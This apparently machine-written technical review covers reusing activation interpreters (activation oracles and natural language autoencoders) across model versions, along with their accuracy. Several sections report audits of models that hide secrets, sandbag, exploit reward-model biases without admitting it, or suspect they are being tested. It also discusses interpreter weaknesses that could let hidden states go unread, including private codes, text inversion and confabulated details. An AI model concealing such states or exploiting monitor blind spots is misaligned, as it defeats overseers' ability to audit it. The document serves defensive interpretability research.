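# Reusing natural-language activation interpreters across model versions and architectures

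## How a language model is trained to describe activations, and what ties it to one model

An activation interpreter is a language model that describes another language model's activations in ordinary language. Activations are the long lists of numbers that a model computes between receiving a text and producing one, and people can't read them directly. Researchers use interpreters mainly for auditing. For example, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Anthropic, 2026) describes using one in safety tests of Claude models to look for signs that a model represented a scenario as a test without saying so.

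Researchers normally train an interpreter for one model (the original model). When a new model appears, they can train a new interpreter or try to reuse the old one. Whether reuse can work depends on what the interpreter learned about the original model.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, called its embedding. These vectors pass through a stack of layers. At each token position, a layer computes a result from the current vector and information from earlier positions, then adds that result to the vector. The running total is called the residual stream. The activations that interpreters read are states of this stream, one vector for each token position after each layer.

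Such a vector can hold information about a word the model has not yet written. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model ended the second line with "rabbit". The interpreter's description of the activation at the line break, before any of the second line was written, repeatedly mentions a rabbit. To test whether the model uses this content, the researchers changed the description to mention a mouse, a house and cheese, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the activation at the line break. When the added difference was large enough, "rabbit" vanished from the completions and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, though the intervention succeeded only about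 half the time. The description also included a confabulated quotation, a phrase about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt.

### Activation oracles

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, insert an activation into a language model's own processing and have the model describe it, without training it to do so. The same year, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended questions about activations, and fine-tuned a model on examples with known answers. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained on a much broader mixture of questions and called the resulting interpreter an activation oracle.

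An activation oracle starts as a copy of the original model. Karvonen and colleagues keep the copied weights fixed and train a LoRA adapter, a small set of added weights. To make a training example, they run the original model on some text and record its residual stream at a quarter, half or three quarters of the model's depth, either at one token or over a run of neighbouring tokens. Switching the adapter off turns the oracle back into the original model, so they don't need a second model to produce the activations.

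Next they write a prompt for the oracle. It contains the number of the layer the vectors came from, one placeholder (a question mark) for each vector, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" As the oracle processes the prompt, they add each vector to its residual stream at the matching placeholder:

$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

Here $h_i$ is the oracle's own state at placeholder $i$, and $v_i$ is the vector from the original model. Dividing $v_i$ by its length keeps only its direction, and multiplying by the length of $h_i$ makes the added vector as long as the existing state. The vector is added at layer 1, so the oracle has to learn to use a kind of vector that the original model forms only in much later layers. Pan and colleagues had replaced the placeholder's state instead of adding to it. When Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement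 at layer 1, the size of the activations grew 100,000-fold during training.

The oracle then learns to produce the right answer through ordinary supervised training on about a million examples. Of these, 600,000 are context prediction tasks, in which the oracle receives activations from a passage and must produce the tokens just before or after that passage. Half the passages are web text and half are chat. The oracle predicts at most 20 tokens according to the paper's main text, or 50 according to its appendix. Another 336,000 examples are yes-or-no questions adapted from seven classification datasets on sentiment, verb tense, the truth of a statement and similar properties. The last 64,000 come from Pan and colleagues' data. In these, the original model converses under a standing instruction, such as to talk like a pirate, and the oracle answers questions such as "What is the assistant's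 tone?"

A person with the full text could give nearly all of these answers. The training never rewards the oracle for reporting something that can be learned only from the model's activations, so any ability to do this must come from generalization.

Training takes modest compute. Karvonen and colleagues needed about 10 hours on an H100 graphics processor for Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and 90 hours of H200 time for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later revised the method in *Building Better Activation Oracles*. They trained on text that the original model had generated, improved the conversational data, fed in activations from more layers and changed the injection formula. They report marginal gains in capability and substantial gains in ease of use.

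### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle requires questions with known answers, which limits the training to properties that researchers can label. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues is trained without labels for what an activation means. One model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and a second model, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from that text alone. A description counts as good if the recovered activation is close to the original.

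The verbalizer and the reconstructor both have the original model's architecture. The verbalizer's fixed prompt asks for an explanation and contains one special token. The researchers scale the activation to a fixed length, substitute it for that token's embedding, and sample a description. The reconstructor has only the layers up to the one under study. It processes the description inside a second fixed prompt, and a learned affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) converts its activation at the last token into the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the map is necessary because the reconstructor ends in the state of a model that has just read a description inside a prompt, while the target is the state of a model that has read the original text.

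Training minimizes the average squared distance between the activation $h$ and its reconstruction from a sampled description $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim AV(\cdot\mid h)}\left[\lVert h - AR(z)\rVert^2\right]$$

$AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. All vectors are scaled to length 1 before the comparison, so only direction matters, as with the oracle. The squared distance equals $2 - 2\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between the original and reconstructed vectors. It is 0 for a perfect reconstruction, 2 for a vector at right angles and 4 for one in the opposite direction.

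Since a raw distance is hard to judge, researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

The denominator is the error from ignoring the description and always guessing the mean activation $\bar h$. An FVE of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing the mean, and a negative value is worse. The model card *nla qwen2.5 7b L20 av*, for a released NLA that reads the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, gives an FVE of 0.752 on the kind of text used in training, so the reconstruction from the description misses about a quarter of the variance. The mean and spread in this formula are specific to one model, so an FVE for another model's activations is hard to interpret without knowing which model's mean and spread were used.

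Training cannot begin with the loss alone because, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found, an untrained verbalizer produces nonsense when given a mid-layer activation in place of a word embedding, an input it has never seen before. They therefore begin with a warm start. They cut snippets of text off at random points, record the activation at the last token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 write a short analysis of each snippet, listing the features a language model would need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to produce this analysis from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the analysis. The warm start alone typically brings the FVE to 0.3 or 0.4, and the style of Claude's summaries persists through all later training.

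The reconstructor can learn by regression, with descriptions as inputs and activations as targets. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because its output is a sequence of discrete words, and the reconstruction error can't flow back through them as a gradient. It samples several descriptions of the same activation and receives the negative reconstruction error of each as a reward. The training algorithm, GRPO, then raises the probability of the descriptions that scored better than the rest of their group. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbalizer's starting point helps keep the text readable. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trains its version, which reads layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, for 500 steps, with 256 activations per step and eight descriptions per activation.

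Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated NLAs on three Claude models and measured an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, raising the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half of training on sixteen H100 processors, and avoiding that computation is much of the reason to reuse an NLA.

The loss does not reward a description for being true. The two halves of an NLA learn together, so any wording would work if the reconstructor could turn it back into the right vector, even a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, so the ordinary meaning of the words seems to carry most of the information. But that information is about where a vector lies among one model's activations at one layer.

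### What the interpreter depends on

The most obvious requirement is that the interpreter's vectors have the same number of entries as those of the model it reads. The oracle adds an outside vector to its own stream, and the verbalizer substitutes one for an embedding, so both need the sizes to match. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) explains that an activation can be injected into the oracle because the oracle is a copy of the model it reads, so their dimensions agree. If a new model's vectors have 5,120 entries and the interpreter's have 4,096, the new model's activations cannot be injected.

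An interpreter trained on one model can fail on another of the same width, because a direction in the residual stream has meaning only through the weights that write to it and read from it. In principle, one could rotate a model's entire activation space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model with the same outputs. An interpreter trained on the original model would fail on the rotated one. Similarly, nothing in training makes models that start from different random weights use the same directions. This dependence on one model's directions causes most of the difficulty in reusing an interpreter.

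Both recipes discard the length of the incoming vector, so a uniform tenfold increase in a new model's activations would not by itself cause a problem. The verbalizer receives every vector at the same fixed length (for open models, roughly the 75th percentile of activation lengths at the chosen layer), and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found it sensitive to the choice of length. Rescaling the whole vector can't correct uneven scaling across coordinates. If a few coordinates are much larger in the new model than in the original, they change the vector's direction, which is all the interpreter receives.

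An NLA is also tied to the layer it was trained on. The four released NLAs used in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) each read a single layer: layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, layer 32 of Gemma-3-12B, layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B and layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B. Within one model, this tie is fairly loose. Bazzani and Mossing trained their NLA on layer 24, then gave it activations from other layers of models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it. For six of the secret words, the NLA named the word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. This probably works because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of the stream keeps its form from one layer to the next. That continuity doesn't extend to a model with a different number of layers, which has no particular counterpart to layer 24.

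Newer methods tie the interpreter more closely to one model. Bazzani and Mossing's improved verbalizer takes activations from 28 layers at once. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) takes activations from every layer of the model under study and injects each into the corresponding layer of the oracle. Reading more layers may well make a better interpreter, but connecting it to a different architecture then requires finding a counterpart for each layer.

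Tokenization matters because each activation belongs to a token, and models with different vocabularies split the same sentence differently. One model may encode a word as one token and another as three, so the second model's activation after the first fragment has no counterpart in the first model. The descriptions also depend on token boundaries. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' warm-start instructions require the last part of every analysis to describe the very end of the text, and trained verbalizers end with a remark on the final token. Chat formatting adds more token positions, and formats differ between model families. Karvonen and colleagues got their best results on secret words from the token that opens the assistant's turn. Blasi Núñez and colleagues note that Gemma's format has no separate place for a system prompt.

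The interpreter's least visible dependence is on whatever stayed constant in its training. All of a model's activations share a common component, roughly their mean, and the interpreter was never trained on an input without it. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues subtract one model's activation from another's, the shared component cancels, so they expect the resulting vectors to be unlike the NLA's training inputs, though it still describes many of them usefully. A separately trained model has a different common component. The kind of training text was also largely constant for the Claude NLAs, with about 95% of it pretraining-like, while the open ones got half their reinforcement-learning activations from chat. If an answer was right for every training example, the interpreter can give it without using the vector, and can keep giving it for a model where it is false.

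Only one of these mismatches, a wrong width, stops the procedure; with the others, the interpreter still returns fluent text. Lin and Chanin (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave verbalizers feature directions from a sparse autoencoder, a different interpretability tool, instead of activations, and sometimes got sensible labels. They stress that the trial was unscientific, but it suggests that a verbalizer tolerates some strange inputs, which is encouraging for reuse. It also suggests that a plausible description is weak evidence that the input was of the right kind.

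### Fine-tuned versions and separately trained models

Reuse comes in two cases, which differ in where the new model's weights came from. A fine-tuned version is the original model with its weights changed by further training. It keeps the vector width, the number of layers and normally the tokenizer, and if the weights changed only a little, most directions keep their meaning. Researchers can then inject its activations unchanged into the old interpreter. Karvonen and colleagues tested this with oracles that had never received an activation from a fine-tuned model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer between fine-tuned versions, but say they did not study it carefully. According to *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), this case is also more common in practice, since an auditor is more likely to receive a fine-tuned copy than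 the model the verbalizer was trained on. The paper adds that training a new verbalizer for each copy would cost more than the audit.

Whether an interpreter works on a related model depends more on how far the weights moved than on whether the model is labeled "fine-tuned". Qwen2.5-Coder-7B descends from the same base model as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but its developers continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code. Blasi Núñez and colleagues found the Qwen2.5-7B NLA unusable on it, even though its activation vectors are the right size.

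A separately trained model starts from its own random weights. Its activation vectors usually have a different width from another model's, and even when the widths match, the directions don't correspond. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) gives this mismatch as the reason existing verbalizers are hard to reuse across model families, architectures and sizes. A new version in the same product line may be fine-tuned from its predecessor or trained from scratch, and the version number doesn't show which.

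However, studies of representational similarity, the starting point for *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), find related geometric structure across independently trained models. Texts that lie close together in one model's activation space tend to lie close together in another's. This similarity may make possible an interface, a learned map from the new model's activations to inputs that the interpreter can use.

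## How often the interpreter is right about the model it was trained on

An interpreter makes mistakes about the model it was trained on, and it will probably make at least as many about a new one. If three quarters of its specific claims about the original model are false, and a similar share are false for the new model, the link between the two models may be adding no errors. Researchers therefore need to know the error rate for native explanations (explanations of the original model's activations) before they can judge any others.

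### Correct themes and false details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the errors of their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6. They ran it on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, pick out the claims in each explanation that the text could confirm or refute. Haiku then judged whether each claim was true and whether it concerned a theme, a named entity or a detail such as a quotation. Haiku made some mistakes, but claims about themes were clearly more likely to be true than claims about specifics. Independent researchers who later retrained a smaller NLA quote the Opus NLA's rates of true claims as 64% for themes, 28% for entities and 24% for details.

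Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For the Korean passage, the NLA named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. A reader can learn roughly what the text is about from such an explanation, but most of the plausible details it gives are wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often each claim made at the final token also appeared at the earlier ones. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true, so the researchers give more weight to details that appear at several tokens. Repetition is weaker evidence than independent confirmation, because neighbouring activations share most of their context and the interpreter could make the same mistake on all of them.

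All of these figures are for claims about the input text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked against the text, and the error rate for such claims could be higher or lower.

Accuracy also varies a great deal between NLAs. The independent researchers trained theirs on Qwen2.5-7B and had Claude Opus 4.8 score its claims on 1,000 new texts, and it judged only 7.6% true. They used a different judge and scoring prompt, so part of the gap may come from the measurement. But their NLA seems to have been much less accurate than the Opus NLA even though it reconstructed activations better, with an FVE of 0.70 against 0.61.

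Activation oracles answer questions, so researchers can score their answers directly. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the activation at the last token of a short text (at most 64 tokens), with one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. On a scale from 0 to 1, an oracle for Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.38 on gist and 0.47 on detail, and one for the larger Mistral-Small-24B scored 0.45 and 0.54. These scores may understate what oracles can do, because the paper proposes a competing method and because reading a single token's activation is a hard test. The Llama oracle answered 99.9% of the questions, so it almost never indicated that it couldn't answer.

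The oracle did better on details than on gist, the reverse of the NLA pattern. This may be because a question about a detail already narrows down the answer, which also makes wrong answers harder to recognize. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a case in which a model had deliberately underperformed on a question about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle made up a story about users choosing a memorable brand name. Simple rewordings of a question also raised or lowered their oracles' scores by about ten percentage points. Zhao and colleagues point out that we can't tell from a wrong answer whether the oracle failed to read the activation or read it correctly and answered badly.

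### Why good reconstruction doesn't make a description true

The reconstruction loss compares two vectors and doesn't test whether the description's claims are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives the example of a description that says a state occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", then adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first part to recover the vector. Replacing the second part with a false account of what the state does would change the loss only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction.

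Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested how much the reconstruction depends on true claims by deleting claims one at a time. Deleting a true claim usually raised the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim raised it more than deleting an unrelated one. The trends were noisy, and the team calls the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a less favourable reading, in which the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the topic, and true claims are the closest on average. The trend over training favours this reading, because false claims should have become rarer if the loss penalized claims for being false, but their rate stayed roughly flat.

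*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested separately whether an NLA's description matches the right conversation and whether its individual claims are correct. The first test, on 40 conversations, compared the description of an activation with descriptions of activations from other conversations, using the reconstructor to score which came closer to the real vector. The right description came closer in all 320 comparisons. The second test compared each description with a copy in which another model had changed a single claim. The original came closer in only 60.2% of 35 cases, with a standard error of 6.7 points, which is about one and a half standard errors above chance.

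This experiment assumes that the original description is true, a weakness Denamganaï acknowledges. Given how many details NLAs get wrong, some of the edits probably replaced one false claim with another, in which case there was no reason to expect a better reconstruction from the original. The edited copies also shared at least 96% of their words with the originals, so their reconstructions were bound to be close. Still, a perfect score at matching descriptions to activations is clearly not much evidence that a particular claim is right.

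Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, ran a larger version of this test on a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B. He replaced 1,517 specific claims, one at a time, with false alternatives and counted a claim as "grounded" if the change noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The NLA's reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, yet only about 2% of the claims were grounded. The true share is higher, because in a control the test detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time.

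Dingeto also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a property directly from an activation. After correction for chance, they recovered specific facts about 6% of the time and the gist about 18%. Much of the detail seems to be missing from the activation at that layer. The verbalizer writes in a style that calls for specifics, so it may make them up when the activation contains none, which would explain the correct themes and false details.

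A private code between the verbalizer and the reconstructor would be a worse failure. Dingeto trained small NLAs on synthetic texts whose contents he knew exactly, and private codes appeared in all five runs. No one has found them in the larger NLAs. When a model outside the training pair paraphrased the descriptions Denamganaï studied, the reconstruction moved only 2.1% of the distance to another conversation's description.

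The warm start and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty keep the text readable. The penalty limits how far the verbalizer's word probabilities drift from where the warm start left them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that without the warm start, some early runs ended up producing garbled text even as the FVE rose. But the warm start and the penalty only hold the verbalizer near its starting point, so if the summaries used for the warm start are false, they can help keep the verbalizer's output inaccurate.

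The independent researchers who retrained the Qwen2.5-7B NLA tested this by changing the summaries. First, they had Claude end every summary with a call for the destruction of Carthage. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 steps, presumably because it used up words without helping the reconstruction. In a second test, they told Claude to make every statement about the text false. After the warm start, this NLA had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the normal one. By the end of training, it reconstructed almost as well as the normal NLA, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, although only 0.7% of its claims were true. The normal NLA's share of true claims also fell during training, from 21% to 7.6%. The researchers used one small model and a fifth of the usual training data, so the figures may not hold for larger NLAs.

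The end of the text probably explains a lot of this. Even when told to lie, Claude nearly always quoted the last word correctly. When the researchers trained an NLA using only the final paragraph of each summary, the one about the last token, it reached an FVE of 0.67. Similarly, Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the original text, with no description, and it reached 0.64. The NLA they compared it with reached about 0.8. A high FVE can therefore come mostly from a good paraphrase of the last few words.

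Longer training doesn't reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing tracked scores on several auditing tests during training, and every score improved over the first 100 steps. The NLAs then got worse at naming the technique behind a maths answer and at dating a piece of prose, while the reconstruction kept improving.

Adding a reward for accuracy reduced false claims. To compute the reward, Claude Opus 4.8 checked each description against the text and against sampled continuations. Descriptions became vague when the reward was applied throughout training, but applying it only for the last 50 steps made claims substantially more accurate without making them vague. Claude ignored any claim it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state, so the method improves the claims that an auditor could have verified anyway.

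### Text inversion

An interpreter's answer can be correct but useless to an auditor if the interpreter only recovers the words of the prompt from the activation and infers the answer from them, as any reader could. This is called text inversion. For example, suppose an oracle outputs that a model is unsure about modular arithmetic, and the words "modular arithmetic" come just before the token whose activation it was given. The answer adds nothing to what an auditor could learn by reading the prompt.

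More than half of oracles' training examples involve reproducing nearby text. NLAs also reproduce some of the text, sometimes quoting whole sentences. They can't copy everything, because a description has fewer than 500 tokens and many of the training texts are longer, but the 12-token result shows that they don't need to copy much.

The usual check gives the interpreter the input text instead of the activation. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) finds that on some standard tasks, descriptions of activations add nothing beyond what the interpreter can get from the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all five of their tests of informativeness. They use those tests only to compare NLAs with one another.

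Another independent group tried the released oracles for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on safety tasks, some designed so that nearby words would not reveal the answer. The clearest test used pairs of maths problems, one complete and one missing a necessary number. The researchers collected 54 neutral phrases, such as "No, because it's a", that appeared in the model's reasoning on both versions of a problem. They gave the oracle the activations over each phrase and asked whether the problem was missing information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59% of the time when the problem was complete.

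The oracle did little better on other tasks. The group took questions on which Qwen3-32B changes its answer to suit the user's stated preference, and asked the oracle whether the user had influenced the answer. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning that a randomly chosen influenced response scored higher than a randomly chosen uninfluenced one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A probe reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data and tested the oracle on only 20 prompts. When they asked the oracle for the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model had written it, the oracle kept answering 10 or 12, even when the correct answer was 138 or −8369.

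They also collected about 2,300 points at which the model was about to abandon a line of reasoning, and asked the oracle why. About 10% of the answers were specific and correct. After they removed the cases that a language model could solve from the preceding text, about 5% remained. They then edited the earlier reasoning in 15 cases to change why the model turned back. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it was repeating a keyword from just before the tokens it had been given.

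The group concluded that text inversion makes oracles hard to evaluate, while vagueness and hallucination make them hard to use. In one sample of 77 answers, about half were vague or generic. The group also warned that an interpreter built from the model it reads may answer from its own knowledge instead of the activation. Their oracle started as a copy of Qwen3, which avoids certain subjects that are politically sensitive in China, and so it had the same knowledge. It seemed able to reveal what Qwen3 was withholding, but it sometimes revealed more when given no activation at all than when given one. Training it to answer questions had apparently weakened the censorship.

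Text inversion doesn't explain every success. The same group added a "pirate" vector to the model's activations, too weakly for a reader to notice any change in the output, and the oracle detected it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* reports a cleaner case. Three models, fine-tuned from the same base to hint at different secret words, processed the same prompt, and the verbalizer gave a different answer for each.

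Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age, the period in which a passage of prose was written, or the native language of an essay's author. It did better with NLA descriptions of four to eight activations than with the text for almost all of the 32 ways of asking. So the descriptions brought out information that the model had picked up but couldn't report when asked. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than either from the text alone, so an auditor with access to a stronger model would have gained little from the NLA. Whether an interpreter adds anything depends on which model reading the text it is compared with.

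### Evidence that descriptions reflect what the model uses

The best evidence for NLAs comes from predictions that researchers then tested by other means. One is the carrot couplet, in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description and changed the rhyme about half the time. If $h$ is the activation at the line break and $\Delta$ is the difference between the reconstructions of the edited and original descriptions, the intervention is:

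$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta\rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to the activation. When $\alpha$ was 0.5 or higher, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", though some of the new endings were odd. Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. On Claude Haiku 3.5, the same replacement consistently produced "mouse", with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier work had located the planning. A failed edit may therefore mean that the NLA was trained at the wrong layer rather than that its description is false.

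Adding a vector built from the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt revealed that even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number, but Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the descriptions and added the resulting vector at a single token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, although neither edited word names a number. They conclude that the NLA had captured the model's belief about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* accepts that the state influences the choice but argues that this state could equally represent the instructions. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public interface.

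An NLA has also pointed to facts that nobody could have inferred from the prompt. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. The NLA's descriptions presented the user as a Russian speaker well before the reply began, which led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect faulty training data. They found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

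Their most demanding test was an audit of a model organism, a model trained to have a hidden flaw. A version of Haiku 3.5 had learned from documents about a fictional Oxford study that the reward models used in training have 52 biases, and had also learned to exploit most of them without admitting it. An AI auditor had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. Auditors with an NLA could succeed without seeing any of the model's training data, while tools based on sparse autoencoders didn't help. The NLA did not help auditors find significantly more of the individual biases. An NLA trained at a later layer did not mention reward models.

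This audit has limited implications for reuse because the researchers built the NLA from the flawed model itself, so its starting weights already contained the fictional study. In their interpretation, training drew out the model's hidden knowledge. An interpreter built from a different model would lack that knowledge and might fail to name the study even if given a perfectly translated activation.

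The NLA also seems to detect when Opus 4.6 suspects a test. The researchers sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and marked the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. They marked more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model never voiced the suspicion. They also marked two of 50 ordinary coding transcripts, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the NLA were reading a belief, but *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* objects that a state that merely registers artificial-looking prompts would behave in the same way. In a blackmail scenario, the NLA missed some cases, finding awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

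### What to record before any transfer

Reconstruction quality, the number that usually comes with a released NLA, is not enough to judge a transfer by. Before connecting a new model, researchers should measure the following on the original one, with the same texts, token positions, judge and scoring prompts that they will use later:

- The FVE on held-out text, along with the mean and variance used to compute it. It needs a baseline beside it: the FVE of a reconstructor that receives only the last dozen tokens.
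- The share of claims that are true, counted separately for themes, entities and details, and again for claims that recur at neighbouring tokens. The share of vague or uncheckable claims belongs here too, since an interpreter can raise its accuracy by saying less.
- How often the reconstructor prefers a description that a judge has checked to a copy with one claim made false. Checking first avoids the assumption in Denamganaï's version.
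- The score on each auditing task of a reader with only the text. There should be two such readers, the original model and the strongest model available.
- The interpreter's score with no activation, which shows how much it answers from its own knowledge.
- How often it reports the property of interest where the property is absent, and how often it misses it where it is present. A model organism supplies the second figure.
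- How far the results move between repeated samples, between wordings of a question and, where several training runs exist, between runs. Bazzani and Mossing found so much variation between runs on one test, which asked whether a model knew it had made something up, that they didn't use it to compare NLAs.
- For edited descriptions, how often the edit changes the model's output as intended, against a random vector of the same length.

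## Reading a fine-tuned version with the ancestor's interpreter

If the new model is a fine-tuned version of the ancestor, the easiest way to reuse the ancestor's interpreter is to inject the new model's activations into it without an interface. Interpreters trained only on the ancestor have identified words, facts and habits that the model acquired during fine-tuning. They do worse when fine-tuning has changed the activations a lot, and they can miss a trait that the ancestor already had.

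### Secrets that only the new model has learned

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on models trained to conceal information. Twenty versions of Gemma-2-9B play the game Taboo, each giving hints about one secret word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever saying it. Other versions of Gemma learned the user's gender from their training examples but deny knowing it. A version of Llama-3.3-70B receives an extra instruction in base64, a simple text encoding, and follows it without revealing it.

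The researchers sent each model a prompt demanding its secret, which the model didn't reveal. They then injected the activations from that prompt into the oracle and asked it a direct question, such as "What is the secret word in this text?" The oracle named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier activation-reading method. On the encoded instruction it scored 59%, compared with 52%. It also beat the earlier methods at identifying the user's gender. Those methods used pipelines of up to four steps, tuned by hand for each task.

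The encoded instruction is the weakest of these tests, because anyone who can decode base64 can read the secret in the prompt. A summary of the work published by Anthropic reports that ordinary prompting did better on this task, since it could get the model to reveal the secret. The Taboo result is better evidence of transfer, though the oracle missed the word about four times in five.

Karvonen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on the biographies of 100 invented people. They shuffled the facts so that a name gave no clue to them; a man called Ahmed Hassan might come from Italy and play cricket. They then gave the fine-tuned model only "My name is" and a name, and asked the oracle questions such as what that person's favourite food was. For the open models, oracles got about 14% right, and the same models without oracle training got about 5%. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 got 35%. These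 scores may be low because the facts are hard to find in the activations by any method. The fine-tuned models answered over 80% of open questions about the people correctly but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%.

In one respect, a fine-tuned version is a cleaner test than the original model. An oracle that starts as a copy of the model it reads may answer from its own knowledge, as happened with Qwen3 and Chinese politics. The ancestor's oracle never learned the invented biographies or the secret words, so if it answers correctly more often than chance, the information must have come through the activations.

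For NLAs, the same-text comparison in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* rules out hints in the text that the activations encode as the source of the secret word. Across twelve Taboo models built from four base models, unchanged verbalizers name the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. When models with the same base read identical text, the descriptions name the model's own word at 12% to 25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

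Scores can be much higher when the model is actively using the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on five secret words and recorded activations from the model's replies instead of from the prompt. When the reply gave a hint, an oracle trained on the original Qwen3-8B named the exact word 93% of the time. Part of that score probably comes from the hints, because a reader who sees a good clue can guess the word too. Anthropic's summary describes this as a general problem, in which an oracle might combine several clues about a user and conclude that the user is Irish even if the model never did. But recovery stayed strong when Bersia and Gaintseva had the model write controlled, uninformative text, so hints aren't the whole explanation. Recovery was weaker for models trained to refuse questions about the secret than for models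 trained to help the user guess.

### Subtracting the ancestor's activations

All of these results come from raw activations, injected just as the new model produced them. If researchers also have the ancestor's weights, they can run both models on the same text and inject the difference:

$$\Delta_p(x) = h_p(x;\theta_{\text{new}}) - h_p(x;\theta_{\text{orig}})$$

Here $h_p(x;\theta)$ is the activation at token position $p$ of text $x$ in a model with weights $\theta$. The two models normally share a tokenizer, so their positions match. Most of what both models represent about the text cancels, leaving mainly what fine-tuning changed. This helps an auditor who doesn't know what to look for, because a description of a raw activation is mostly about the text.

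Karvonen and colleagues used activation differences to investigate six models fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous sports. Both versions of each model read a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. The oracle received the differences between the two versions at the first ten tokens, along with the question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" Another language model read ten of the oracle's answers and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. A grader scored each guess from 1 to 5. A score of 2 means the guess had the right subject, and higher scores require noticing that something was wrong with the advice.

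The oracle and the Activation Difference Lens, an earlier method that needs tuning for each task, both averaged about 2. That may have been close to the highest score achievable with these models, because half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat and only one of the six models gave misaligned answers at an appreciable rate outside the subject it was fine-tuned on.

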